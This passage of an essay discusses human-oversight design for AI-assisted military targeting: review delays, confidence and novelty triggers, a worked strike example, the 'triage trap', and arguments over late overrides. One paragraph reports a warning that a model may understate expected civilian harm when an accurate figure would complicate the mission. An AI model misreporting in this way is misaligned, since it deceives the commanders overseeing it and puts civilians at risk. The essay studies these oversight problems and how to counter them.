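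Viteznik took the lower limit from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't gain a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding improves up to about seven seconds. For the upper limit, she cites research in which ten-second delays in position updates made it harder to tell friend from foe. But those delays left people with old data, which is different from giving them longer to consider current data.

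The five-second wait would add only about 83 minutes of reviewing time per 1,000 targets. But unlike a driver, who can look at the road, an officer may have only a score to look at. Viteznik describes an officer with no time to ask whether an intercepted signal came from the ship in the picture. The officer couldn't answer that question in five seconds unless the screen already showed how the system had linked the signal to the ship. Viteznik accurately calls the wait a minimum that makes judgment possible.

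A system could also add friction when its confidence is low. In *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, La Rosa and Beretta describe "cautious" designs that show several options with confidence scores, or no recommendation if the case is too hard. They note that errors in the confidence estimates can make people misuse or neglect the system. Novelty is another possible trigger, and the Navy's quick test uses it along with the stakes and the risk of delay.

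All of these triggers can fail together if the AI supplies their inputs. A school mislabelled as a military facility may look like a familiar, high-confidence target with few civilians at risk. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that a model may understate expected civilian harm if an accurate figure would complicate the mission. At least one trigger should therefore use information from outside the recommendation, such as the age of the site's classification or a separate population map. Sending a few randomly chosen targets for full review would also show how often the triggers miss a mistake.

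### One nomination, step by step

An example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways can show how these proposals might work together. An AI combines intercepted communications between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and residents' posts about military movement. It puts the site on a ranked list with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. The interface steps and details below were added to the example for illustration.

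Suppose the system reports 90% confidence and there are homes nearby. The software first checks whether there is time for deliberation. Nothing suggests that the vehicles are about to leave or attack, so it checks the other triggers. Despite the high confidence rating, the site goes to full review because a mistake could harm people in the homes.

The analyst first sees the images and intercepts without the system's label and records that the vehicles are probably military. The screen then shows the system's recommendation and two reasons to doubt it: the newest image is six days old, and similar covered vehicles came to the site during last year's harvest. The software prompts her to choose the observation that fits the recommendation worst. She chooses the harvest, and the next prompt is for evidence that would show whether the vehicles are military or there for the harvest. She requests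 a drone flight, which shows armoured vehicles under the covers. The commander and the military lawyer receive the recommendation along with her first judgment, the reasons for doubt and the new footage.

Then, as in the original example, intelligence indicates that the target is preparing to move. The analyst asks for options using only aircraft already in the area, and the available munition has a larger blast radius. There is less time, and more civilians are at risk. The screen should show the old and new estimates of civilian harm side by side and require a fresh decision on that point alone. Repeating the questions about the vehicles would waste minutes, because the drone has already answered them. If the commander can't decide before the vehicles leave, a defensible default is not to strike. The case for that default is weaker if the vehicles are about to fire on troops.

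In this example, the analyst can answer the question because drone footage is available. Without the footage, the analyst could have followed the same steps and documented the doubt well, but could not have resolved it.

### Which proposals users have tried

No published experiment appears to have tested this combination in targeting, and most of its parts have only indirect support:

| Proposal | Tests with users | Tested on targeting decisions |
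|---|---|---|
| Reflection machines | Early work in medicine and public safety | No reported test |
| Defeaters | Navy crews used a display that listed evidence for and against a threat | Only as part of the whole display, without machine learning |
| AI that argues the other side | One study with promising results, cited by La Rosa and Beretta | No reported test |
| Visible evidence | Several experiments on explanations | Yes, with Israeli personnel, but not to measure how many errors they caught |
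| Confidence hidden until commitment | Related commit-first designs with clinicians and crowd workers | No reported test |
| One-sentence rationale | Written replies to warnings in *AI Watchdog*, with no clear benefit | No reported test |
| Five-second minimum | Inferred from research on driving and combat identification | No reported test |
| Friction triggered by low confidence | Crowd workers predicting students' results | No reported test |

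La Rosa and Beretta add that researchers have mostly studied one person working with one AI under controlled conditions. A military target, however, passes through analysts, lawyers and commanders. A step that prompts an analyst to think could lead a commander to scrutinize the target less, if he takes the analyst's answers as proof that someone has checked everything. They also warn that adding a delay or requiring people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation may be counterproductive when time is critical.

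### Options the officer never sees

Talbert uses the term "triage trap" for a problem that arises before an officer reaches the approval screen. If the AI presents one building as the best target and filters out the rest, she can't choose among the alternatives, however carefully she thinks. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a person gives too little weight to options she can see.

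In a training exercise, Talbert played on the enemy side, which used an AI to monitor hotel cameras. A man from the opposing team lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The AI ranked that camera's footage below stronger matches elsewhere. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the man by his uneven walk, but only after another sensor had suggested he was gone.

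Talbert proposes that military doctrine specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its uncertainty, even if that slows decisions. This would reveal alternatives the system generated and then dropped, but not those it never considered. To find those, people would have to inspect a sample of the raw material it rejected. If they check 300 rejected items at random and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all rejected items were rejected wrongly. Among 100,000 rejected items, that could still be almost 1,000 mistakes, so sampling can expose a bad filter but will rarely catch a specific mistake, such as missing a man at a side exit.

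For protecting civilians, the most important option missing from the screen is usually an innocent explanation. An officer can always refuse to strike, even when the screen shows only one target, but she may lack a reason to. A rebutting defeater, which is evidence against the system's conclusion, could give her one if the software kept the evidence it had discounted.

### The case against late overrides

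Santoro rejects the idea that more human control is always better when stakes are high. He argues that a last-minute override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because people are under stress and have little time and incomplete information. In his example, soldiers who have heard that a white van may carry explosives look for clues in how each van moves and whether its behaviour is normal for the area. He says engineers can build such clues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person. He also doubts that a tired operator would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data.

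He would have leaders decide in advance how many missed threats and how much risk to civilians they will accept, and build that balance into the system. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing individual targets.

Kahn describes a case where it is safer for people not to intervene. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots not to touch the control stick during a carrier catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make crashes more likely. But engineers can measure immediately whether a launch has gone well, whereas an attacker may never learn who was in a building that was struck, so it is much harder to establish that a targeting system deserves the same trust.

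Santoro's argument is strongest where, as he puts it, the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". Friction is most useful where the operator can get more information. An analyst at Minab with access to the 2019 note would have known something important that the database did not contain. The claim that people do no better than the model in new situations also doesn't show that they are useless. They may make different mistakes from the model, so a disagreement is a good reason to look again if there is time.

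Many targeting decisions aren't last-minute. When planners select a building days ahead, a forcing step can come early, while the officer is under less pressure and can still ask for information. Which cases trigger such a step is one of the design decisions Santoro wants leaders to make in advance.

### Spending the time that AI saves

The article in War on the Rocks concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, but argues that better-designed oversight could keep pace, partly because an AI can do some of the checking. An AI critic could examine a target while the analyst was still forming her first judgment, so any objection would be ready when she finished.

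Kahn describes how the saved time might be used. In a "perfect world", she writes, AI takes over technical detail and people spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether a strike complies with the law of war. Suppose that preparing a target once took two hours and judging it took ten minutes, and that AI cuts the preparation to five minutes. The same staff could then process targets in one of these ways:

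| | Preparing | Judging | Targets in the time one used to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 120 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 |
| With AI, same judging time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 8.7 |
| With AI, three times the judging time | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 3.7 |

Tripling the time for judgment still leaves the force almost four times as fast as before. It seems slow only when compared with the 8.7 targets it could have processed. The argument is weaker for a mobile launcher that will leave in two minutes, because time saved on other targets doesn't give staff longer to judge this one. Staff can prepare for those cases by using the saved time to study the area and agree on what evidence would justify a strike.

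The software doesn't make a command choose the last row. Before the Iran war, planners seem to have used much of the saved time on more targets. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if officers have no reasonable chance to verify a recommendation, the resulting deaths are due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. A reflection machine can't correct that, so the command has to limit how many targets each reviewer receives or add reviewers.
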